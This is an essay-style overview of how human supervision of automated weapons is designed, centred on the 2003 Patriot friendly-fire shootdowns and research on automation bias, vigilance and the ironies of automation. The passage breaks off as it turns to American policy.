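# The Design of Human Oversight Roles in Military Autonomous Systems

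## What it means to supervise a weapon system

Human oversight of a weapon system means monitoring, approving or stopping what an automated weapon or a target-proposing program does. A supervisor is anyone who has this job, and a human check is any point at which a person can approve, change or stop a machine's proposal or action. Human oversight is decades older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for policy on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some 40 militaries have fielded weapons that can select and hit targets by algorithm since the early 1980s. Governments that field these weapons usually promise that a person supervises them.

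The history of air defence shows how operators became supervisors of weapon systems. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how earlier gun crews put up a "curtain of steel", firing at whatever threatened them with little coordination between units. From the mid-1950s, long-range bombers and costly missiles made this approach unaffordable. Commanders now wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, and they used computers to help assign targets. Patriot, the ground-based missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, put some of the decision logic inside the weapon itself. Operators who had once dealt with one aircraft at a time now managed a stock of missiles and monitored a computer's use of it.

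### Kinds of system

Public debate about "autonomous weapons" tends to group together machines that need quite different supervision. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

Automated defensive weapons engage targets that come to them. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land at much longer range. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, was aboard the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An operator can sit at the console of any of these systems throughout the fight. Horowitz explains that when more missiles arrive than a person can handle, a Phalanx operator can switch on the algorithm and let it choose and hit the incoming threats.

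Other weapons find their own target after launch, so people supervise them almost entirely before launch. Horowitz's older example is a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is in the area fires the missile, which later turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after it is fired, and nobody will notice if the radar is on the roof of a school. His newer example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, which flies to an area and runs an image classifier over what it sees until something matches a Russian tank. Some Ukrainian drones fall between these weapons and remotely controlled ones. A pilot flies them until jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, and the onboard software finishes the attack.

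The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator can override it, the department calls it "operator-supervised" but still classes it as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, so a munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026),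 the president gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to the policy, so these definitions may change.

Decision-support systems sort information and nominate targets, but they do not fire weapons. A nomination is a target proposed for attack that nobody has yet approved. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Washington Post, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A pilot may then attack a nominated target with an ordinary bomb. The Pentagon's directive covers only weapon systems, so a stand-alone program of this kind appears to fall outside it, although the program may have more influence over who dies than the bomb's guidance does. After the interview with Horowitz, Schneider concluded that the real risks lie less with killer drones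 than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a machine runs a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. The engineering term comes from Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who started with the problem of space flight. A signal between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so a controller on Earth cannot steer the craft in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the ground and the craft, so that controllers would send goals and the craft would handle the moment-to-moment work.

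Air defence inherited this solution but uses it for the opposite problem. The signal from a Patriot radar reaches its crew almost instantly, but threats arrive so fast that the crew is the slow part.

In Sheridan's scheme, as Hawley and colleagues describe it, the operator works with one computer, which accepts commands and offers advice. A second computer runs the process, and in normal operation the operator never uses it directly. This leaves the operator with a cycle of five activities. In a missile battery, the crew plans by deciding which bases matter most, teaches the machine by entering the settings, monitors it, intervenes when something looks wrong, and learns from the result.

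Researchers who study Patriot disagree slightly about how much of this cycle counts as supervision. Hawley and Mares (2007) defined supervision as effective when soldiers, not the automated system, have the final say on whether to shoot. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, thought that too narrow. Their definition begins well before any shot, with understanding how the mission, the system's parameters and the crew's roles relate, and then setting up the system to match. The wider definition seems better, because a crew that has entered the wrong settings will be approving or refusing bad proposals even if it keeps the final say over a launch.

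### In, on and out of the loop

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank described automation as a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Most of the argument about weapons concerns the middle levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the operator objects within a limited time. From level seven up, it acts first, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the operator afterwards.

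Military writers use simpler terms for roughly the same steps. A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs that person's approval to act, *on the loop* if it acts unless the person stops it, and *out of the loop* if it acts with no chance of intervention. The rule in the first case is called *consent*, and the rule in the second is called *veto*.

Suppose an air-defence battery's radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second, and the computer labels it hostile. The aircraft will be overhead in four minutes.

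Under consent, the computer recommends a launch and waits for the operator's approval. The operator can spend much of those four minutes querying the track, calling battalion headquarters or asking whether a friendly flight is due. If the operator is distracted or unsure and doesn't approve the launch, the system doesn't fire.

Under veto control, the computer announces that it will fire and does so unless the operator rejects the decision in time, so the weapon launches if the operator is too distracted to respond. According to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to reject the decision. The aircraft covers less than four kilometres in that time. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to rule out a false target on the screen or to confirm through another channel whether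 the aircraft is friendly.

With the person out of the loop, the computer fires as soon as the track meets the firing criteria. The crew last influenced the decision to fire on this aircraft when they entered those criteria and switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier.

The choice between consent and veto is largely a choice about what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An inattentive crew would let an enemy bomber through under consent, but would kill the pilot of a returning friendly jet under veto. The case for veto rests on speed. With a ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second instead of an aircraft, the four minutes shrink to 40 seconds, which leaves very little time to wait for approval. Hawley and colleagues note that Patriot intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode with operators watching, but that it also fired on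 friendly aircraft, especially in 2003.

The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a particular decision at a particular moment. Patriot requires the crew's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode and fires unless they veto it in automatic mode, so the same crew can move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left it in automatic. A pilot who fires a radar-homing missile is in the loop for the launch and out of the loop afterward. A decision-support system always leaves a person formally in the loop, because someone must approve each nomination, but the label doesn't indicate whether that person spent an hour on it or a few seconds.

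Perhaps for this reason, the phrase "human in the loop" matters less in official policy than in speeches about it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and world leaders often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version of the directive.

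### Who "the human" is

Several people besides the operator at the console shape what happens to the aircraft, and most of them make their choices before it takes off.

The designer decides what the computer treats as hostile, what the screen shows, and whether the operator has 15 or 30 seconds to use a veto. The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The designer can change all of this before the weapon is fielded, but afterward only through modifications and software updates, which come too late to affect how the system handles an aircraft already on the radar.

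Testers come next, and while there is still time to fix the system, they can show that it confuses one kind of track with another. Under American policy, they should test it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They have the most influence before the system is fielded, and they regain influence whenever its software changes, because the changes also need testing.

Under the directive, lawyers review the intended purchase or modification of a weapon against the law of war. They also help write the rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force. Their work is finished by the time an aircraft is four minutes away, but in a planned strike on a building nominated as a target, a legal adviser may still be able to object until the strike is approved.

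The commander chooses where the battery stands, which airspace it covers and which mode it runs in, and can change the mode or the rules during the fight. Commanders also hold or delegate engagement authority, the formal power to order or permit fire at a target. They may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. Under the White House memorandum, they remain responsible and accountable at every level of command.

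An intelligence analyst supplies the information everyone else relies on to make judgements, such as what enemy aircraft look like on radar, where units are, and what a building is for. A correction from the analyst helps if it arrives before someone acts on the old information. With decision-support software, the analyst is often the first person to look at a nomination, and so may be the real supervisor even if the organisation chart gives that role to someone else.

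The operator comes last, and at a Patriot battery the operator is a small group. Drzymala and colleagues describe a three-person control station, where a tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the system while a third soldier runs communications. A battalion-level post coordinates several stations and can affect each one remotely in limited ways. The officer and the assistant are closest to this aircraft and have the fewest options left. They can approve or refuse, let the launch run or stop it, and perhaps ask one question first. The designer, who never saw the aircraft, had far more options. A promise that "a human" remains in control is hard to assess until someone specifies which of these people it refers to and what that person can still change.

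### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Even supervisors who have time and authority can rely too heavily on the machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, describe people becoming less attentive to sources that contradict the automation. Drzymala and colleagues describe the bias as accepting a system's recommendations without critical thought.

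Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a Patriot crew might let a launch proceed against a friendly jet that the system has misclassified, the kind of failure behind the shootdowns of 2003. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a targeting program might warn of hospitals near a proposed strike but rely on a list that lacks a clinic opened last month. An analyst who sees no warning might then approve the strike without opening a recent photograph that shows ambulances outside the clinic.

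Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which an operator rejects a machine's correct advice. Patriot radars close to one another can produce false targets, called "ghosts", on the operator's screen. A crew that has spent a week dismissing ghosts might well dismiss a real missile too. Their distrust would be reasonable given their experience, which is part of why this error is hard to train away.

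Supervisors can err by trusting the machine too much or too little, so how often they overrule it shows very little about how good they are. A supervisor who refuses every engagement never approves a wrong target, but also never stops an incoming missile. Soldiers may underrate the danger of trusting too much. When Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot personnel to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, automation bias came second from last. Warrant officers, who specialise in the technical side of air defence, worried about it more than the others did, but this is only weak evidence because fewer than thirty people were interviewed.

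Crews that supervise weapon systems often have little influence over what the weapon does, even when they have a veto, a screen and a legal duty of care and should, on paper, be able to stop a bad shot. Why does this happen? What do armed forces say the supervisor is there for, and can one person do that job? What time, information, training and authority does a supervisor need to catch a wrong target?

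## How supervisors lose control: Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews had a screen to watch, rules on when to fire and the power to stop a launch. In less than two weeks they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that campaign, of which nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft.

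John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, is the main source on how this happened. He was an air defence officer in the early 1970s, worked on studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s, and led the laboratory's assessment after the shootdowns. He is also a critic with a long-standing argument to defend, so the separate British and American investigations of the same events are a useful check on his account.

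### A mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on the earlier Hawk missile system. The computer gave more help, but a person still authorised each shot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the main contractor's engineers where the automatic mode's firing logic came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system to enter service, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

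Safeguard was built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once a person gave approval, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for that mission, because a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, in airspace shared with friendly jets, and its computer is far more likely to misidentify what the radar detects. The designers included the automatic mode anyway, partly because it was available and partly because they could imagine Cold War battles where it might be useful.

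The automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing. Hawley criticizes it for having few "decision leverage points", places where operators could influence the firing logic during an engagement. A crew could let the computer run the engagement or switch back to semi-automatic mode, which gave too little support against ballistic missiles. They had no setting in which the computer quickly did the tracking and calculating, then waited for a person's consent to launch. The Army added a similar setting only after the shootdowns.

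Hawley and his colleagues had found early on that the firing logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and the steps of intercepting one were too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each of them. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode and launched interceptors. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had brought down 41 of 42 Scuds. A year later, a congressional panel concluded that the true figure was at most four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still examining the dispute in 1999, in *Technical Debate over Patriot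 Performance in the Gulf War*.

The triumphant account of Patriot's performance seems to have prevailed inside the Army. Hawley describes a force that came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft while the system was in automatic mode. The Army then cut operator training and put less experienced people in the crews. Automatic operation, which the original guidance had ruled out, became normal practice.

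### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, shortly before 3 a.m. local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public reconstruction, summarising the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

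The Tornado carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. A radar unit sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. The ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF before the engines started, and it worked. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the two crew members probably didn't know their IFF wasn't working.

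The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. The board thought the poor communications might have contributed to that failure too.

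The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards the base. Patriot's computer classified tracks by their flight profile and by whether they answered IFF. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on a radar, were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met these criteria, so the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its IFF, got no reply, and fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. Their missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet.

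The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but the difference matters because the crew might have been able to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. According to the board, the aircraft would probably have been saved if the crew had simply waited, because the computer would have relabelled it as its flight path changed.

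The board found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures had been written without taking into account where the Patriot batteries were. An early report, carried in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had blamed the crew for failing to enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

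### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile launched, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still classify tracks and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the account of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command post coordinating the batteries, and the command post marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it and the troops it was defending were the target. Each report made the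 operators more confident that the other was correct.

They probably had less reason for confidence than it seemed. Hawley says investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had challenged the claims of success in 1991, suspected that nearby batteries were picking up each other's signals. If he was right, the same fault produced both reports, so the second did little to confirm the first.

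The tactical director at the command post then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only that the battery should prepare to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the computer had already classified a track as hostile, and only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch. When a launcher switched to ready, the system fired. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

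Two interceptors flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist. This model of interceptor switches on its own seeker near the end of flight, and the seeker found Lieutenant Nathan White's jet. White had radioed that he saw the launches, and tried to evade the interceptors. He had less than ten seconds, according to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

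The official summary differs from Hawley's account in places. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered two missiles launched. In the wording NBC News quotes from the summary, which is closer to Hawley's version, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and someone violated the procedures for doing so. Central Command also said the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, but Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew there was a jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight, a judgment Hawley thought was made in hindsight.

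### Why nobody stopped the launches

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how such incidents had become almost inevitable in the air defence branch, rather than another analysis of the two nights. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train.

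The loss of control began with the system's design. Hawley and his team used the term "undisciplined automation" for cases where designers automate whatever they can and leave people to handle the rest. The F/A-18 case shows the effect most clearly. Crews had so few ways to influence the firing logic that commanders had to improvise one from launcher status, a setting meant for something else. Nothing would launch until a person acted, which made this check look like consent. But the action that released the weapon was also the ordinary way to prepare it, so the tactical director could authorise a shot without deciding to.

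Complacency had built up over a much longer period. The British board found that the Army trained its Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and Hawley describes the branch's culture in almost the same words. Complacency usually sets in when long success makes people stop checking. Here the success was partly imaginary, if the congressional panel was right about 1991. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley found that this information never reached operator training or procedures, and crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

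Such trust was riskier than it looked because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the computer had recognised every real missile and mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 13 alarms over the month, four of them false. The two actual shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. The true error rate per aircraft seen was higher, since many of those flights never came near a Patriot radar, but the arithmetic shows how a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in nearly one engagement out of five.

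Crews also had a reason to fire quickly. Luca Bertuccelli, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004) that a missed ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch at a jet would kill fewer than ten. A crew that accepted this comparison would fire on a doubtful track. This explains some of the haste, but not why crews had so few ways to check what a doubtful track was.

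The first problem Vane named was vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long watch. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes late in their shifts. In Norman Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948 as *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second. Twelve times in every half-hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Hawley and colleagues drew on later research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. They added that designers often try to keep operators attentive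 by making them fill in a log, but that people can do this without thinking about what they write.

A failure of vigilance in this narrow sense describes the two shootdowns less well than Vane's remark suggests. Both crews saw the symbol for a hostile missile and reacted quickly, but they didn't look for evidence that the symbol was wrong. Vane's other phrase, a "lack of cognizance" of what was on the displays, describes that failure better. Long quiet shifts may well have left the crews less prepared to look, but neither inquiry's published findings show this directly.

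The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have only been monitoring a task are slow to take it over, because they have to work out what is happening before they can act. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, at five levels of control ranging from doing the task by hand to full automation. When the expert system failed and they had to decide alone, those who had been working under full automation took longer than those who had worked by hand, and they understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

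The tactical director's lapse over the firing mode looks like a case of this. He was directing a process without its current state in mind, and had seconds to work it out. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a harder problem, because even if they had followed every track closely, they would still have lacked the data link and IFF codes they needed.

A more recent case suggests that even several minutes may not be enough time to intervene. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s during operations against Houthi missile attacks. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Confusion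 in the command team may explain the delay just as well as automation does.

The remaining mechanism is loss of skill, which here includes skills that operators never acquired. Operators lose skills they once had when a machine does the work for them, as airline pilots do when they rely too heavily on the autopilot. Hawley and his colleagues had warned about this, but the evidence from 2003 points more to skills that the crews never acquired. The Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement. The British board accepted that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Army personnel practices also tended to place inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions.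 The Army board concluded that crews with such limited training should not be operating a weapon as deadly as Patriot.

### Was the equipment to blame?

A simpler explanation is that the Tornado's transponder failed, the radar produced a false track, and the crews responded as anyone would have to the information on their screens. Central Command's finding on the Tornado is close to this explanation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that investigators found no negligence by the crew.

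The British board agreed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. But it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Each government had some reason to emphasise the other's failings, but their findings don't contradict each other. Several things had to go wrong together, and correcting any one of a number of them might have saved the aircraft.

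That also counts against the Brookings analysis's view that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. If the Tornado's transponder had been working, the same crew with the same automation would not have fired.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the broadest American review. MIT Technology Review reported that the panel found IFF had "performed very poorly" and that Patriot batteries had little or no contact with the radar aircraft tracking friendly planes. The panel also criticised a largely automatic operating protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks that never came, and operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. To address Patriot's own shortcomings, it recommended more operator involvement and control. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called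 the problem behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

Some outside experts put more weight on the technology. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, thought software was Patriot's weak point and doubted that Raytheon understood it well enough. Postol argued that something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because in both shootdowns they had turned sharply to reach aircraft that were not where the supposed missile should have been. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a more general version of the argument, tracing military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It quotes the US Navy's review of a destroyer's collision, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

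The equipment explanation is strongest for the Tornado. The crew's display, the silent transponder and the rules of engagement all favoured firing, and a more skilful crew might have done the same. The explanation is weaker for the F/A-18. Interference explains the false track, but the launch happened because the person in charge gave a routine order without having the firing mode in mind. Better software would have prevented the launch, as would a supervisor who understood the system better.

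Equipment failure is only a partial alternative explanation, because the Army had been relying on the crews to make up for it. Hawley reports that planners knew about the errors in track classification and assumed that operators would compensate for them, but nobody tested whether they could.

### The 1992 warning and the Army's response

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, he had read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. He also wrote a paper making the case, but it went unpublished until an updated version came out in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*. After the shootdowns, he gave the old draft to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry.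 One of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him that the draft had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

This account of the prediction comes from Hawley himself, and the published version differs from the 1992 text, since it discusses the 2003 war and cites later research. He claims only that specialists in human performance can predict the kinds of error a system will produce, and says they are very poor at predicting when errors will occur or how many there will be. The reasons he gives were available to anyone at the time. Patriot's firing logic came from a different kind of war, research had already described how poorly people monitor automation, and there had been close calls in 1991.

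The Army changed a good deal. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone, so it added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot and tested a larger coordination centre in the battalion command post. Instructors began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to query the computer's classifications. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches.

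The Army also replaced the workaround of putting launchers in standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which had the same effect without the drawbacks. It required operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, so an instruction to get ready could no longer also be an instruction to fire.

Hawley was much less impressed by how the Army trained and managed the crews. Training did not get much longer, most of the new material was added to old courses, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they could become proficient. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, written partly to fix faults that the war had exposed. Hawley observed that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in those tests. The request to release the software to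 units mostly left out these human problems. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley also criticizes his own profession. He reviewed 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that his colleagues had mostly studied controls, displays and symbols, and had kept treating the system as if people operated it by hand. When their tests revealed human performance problems, the usual response was to call them isolated training issues for someone to fix later, and most of the time nobody did.

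### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley places Patriot in what the design writer Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, between manual control and automation reliable enough to be left alone. Patriot handles most engagements without help, so its crews get little practice. But it still fails in unusual situations, when the crew must step in quickly and make the right decision. Improving the automation can make these failures rarer while leaving crews even less prepared for them, because they have fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like.

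A person at the console is therefore weak evidence of human control. American law on strategic missile defence has long required a human decision before lethal fire. Hawley says that Patriot and similar systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers would declare the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

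He goes further and suggests that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably at all. This is hard to reconcile with his calls for better training and more operator control. He tries to resolve the tension by letting the degree of automation depend on the threat. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack, and that a crew that interferes too much could get people killed. The computer's speed is worth much less against a lone track in a sky full of friendly aircraft, as in the Tornado's case, and a short delay is often the most useful thing a supervisor can add.

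## Deciding what the supervisor is for

Army planners knew that Patriot misclassified some tracks, and they assumed its crews would compensate for the errors. Designers of automated weapons often reason this way. They list what the machine does badly, usually ambiguous signals, context its sensors can't pick up and situations nobody foresaw, and assign those tasks to a person. This is compensation framing, which justifies the supervisor's role by the machine's weaknesses. Somebody does have to handle what the machine can't, but a list of its weaknesses doesn't show whether a person can, since a task that is too hard for the computer may also be too hard for a tired lieutenant with 15 seconds and one screen.

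### From the Fitts list to Bainbridge

In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It included what engineers now call the Fitts list, a comparison of what people and machines did better at the time. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once. Such lists later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

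A designer who applied the list to an air-defence battery would have the computer follow fifty tracks and calculate the intercepts, and leave the crew to spot odd patterns and decide what they meant. Each assignment looks right by itself, but the first makes the second harder. A crew that isn't following the tracks has only a vague picture of normal traffic, which makes odd patterns hard to spot.

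Fitts and his colleagues anticipated some of this. Their report included a warning, now much less well known than the list, that people are poor monitors and that engineers should be very cautious about assuming a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to automate them out of the system. These designers still leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Because the machine gets the tasks that are easiest to specify, the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, and the designer has usually given little thought to how anyone would do them.

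Bainbridge argued that, in practice, the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and so faces both skill loss and the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a picture of the process. Someone who takes over from an automatic system needs that picture at once, usually when the process is behaving strangely. She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

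An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria. Even an attentive supervisor therefore can't check in real time whether the computer is applying those criteria correctly, and can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the organisation installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the decision, it is also unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

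Bainbridge drew her argument from process control and laboratory research, so she doesn't estimate how often supervisors fail. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit her description closely. Her argument is strongest when the supervisor checks the machine using the same data the machine used, and this limit matters for design. A supervisor who can telephone an air base and ask whether a flight is due home doesn't need to reason better than the computer, because the staff there know something that isn't in the computer's data.

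The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price found the same habit of mind among lawmakers. Their paper *Humans in the Loop* (2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that adding a person to an automated system will combine the strengths of both. Adding a person may just as well combine their weaknesses, as when an inattentive person approves a fast machine's error.

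### What American policy requires of the person

Official texts might be expected to describe the supervisor's job more exactly than designers do. Mostly they don't.

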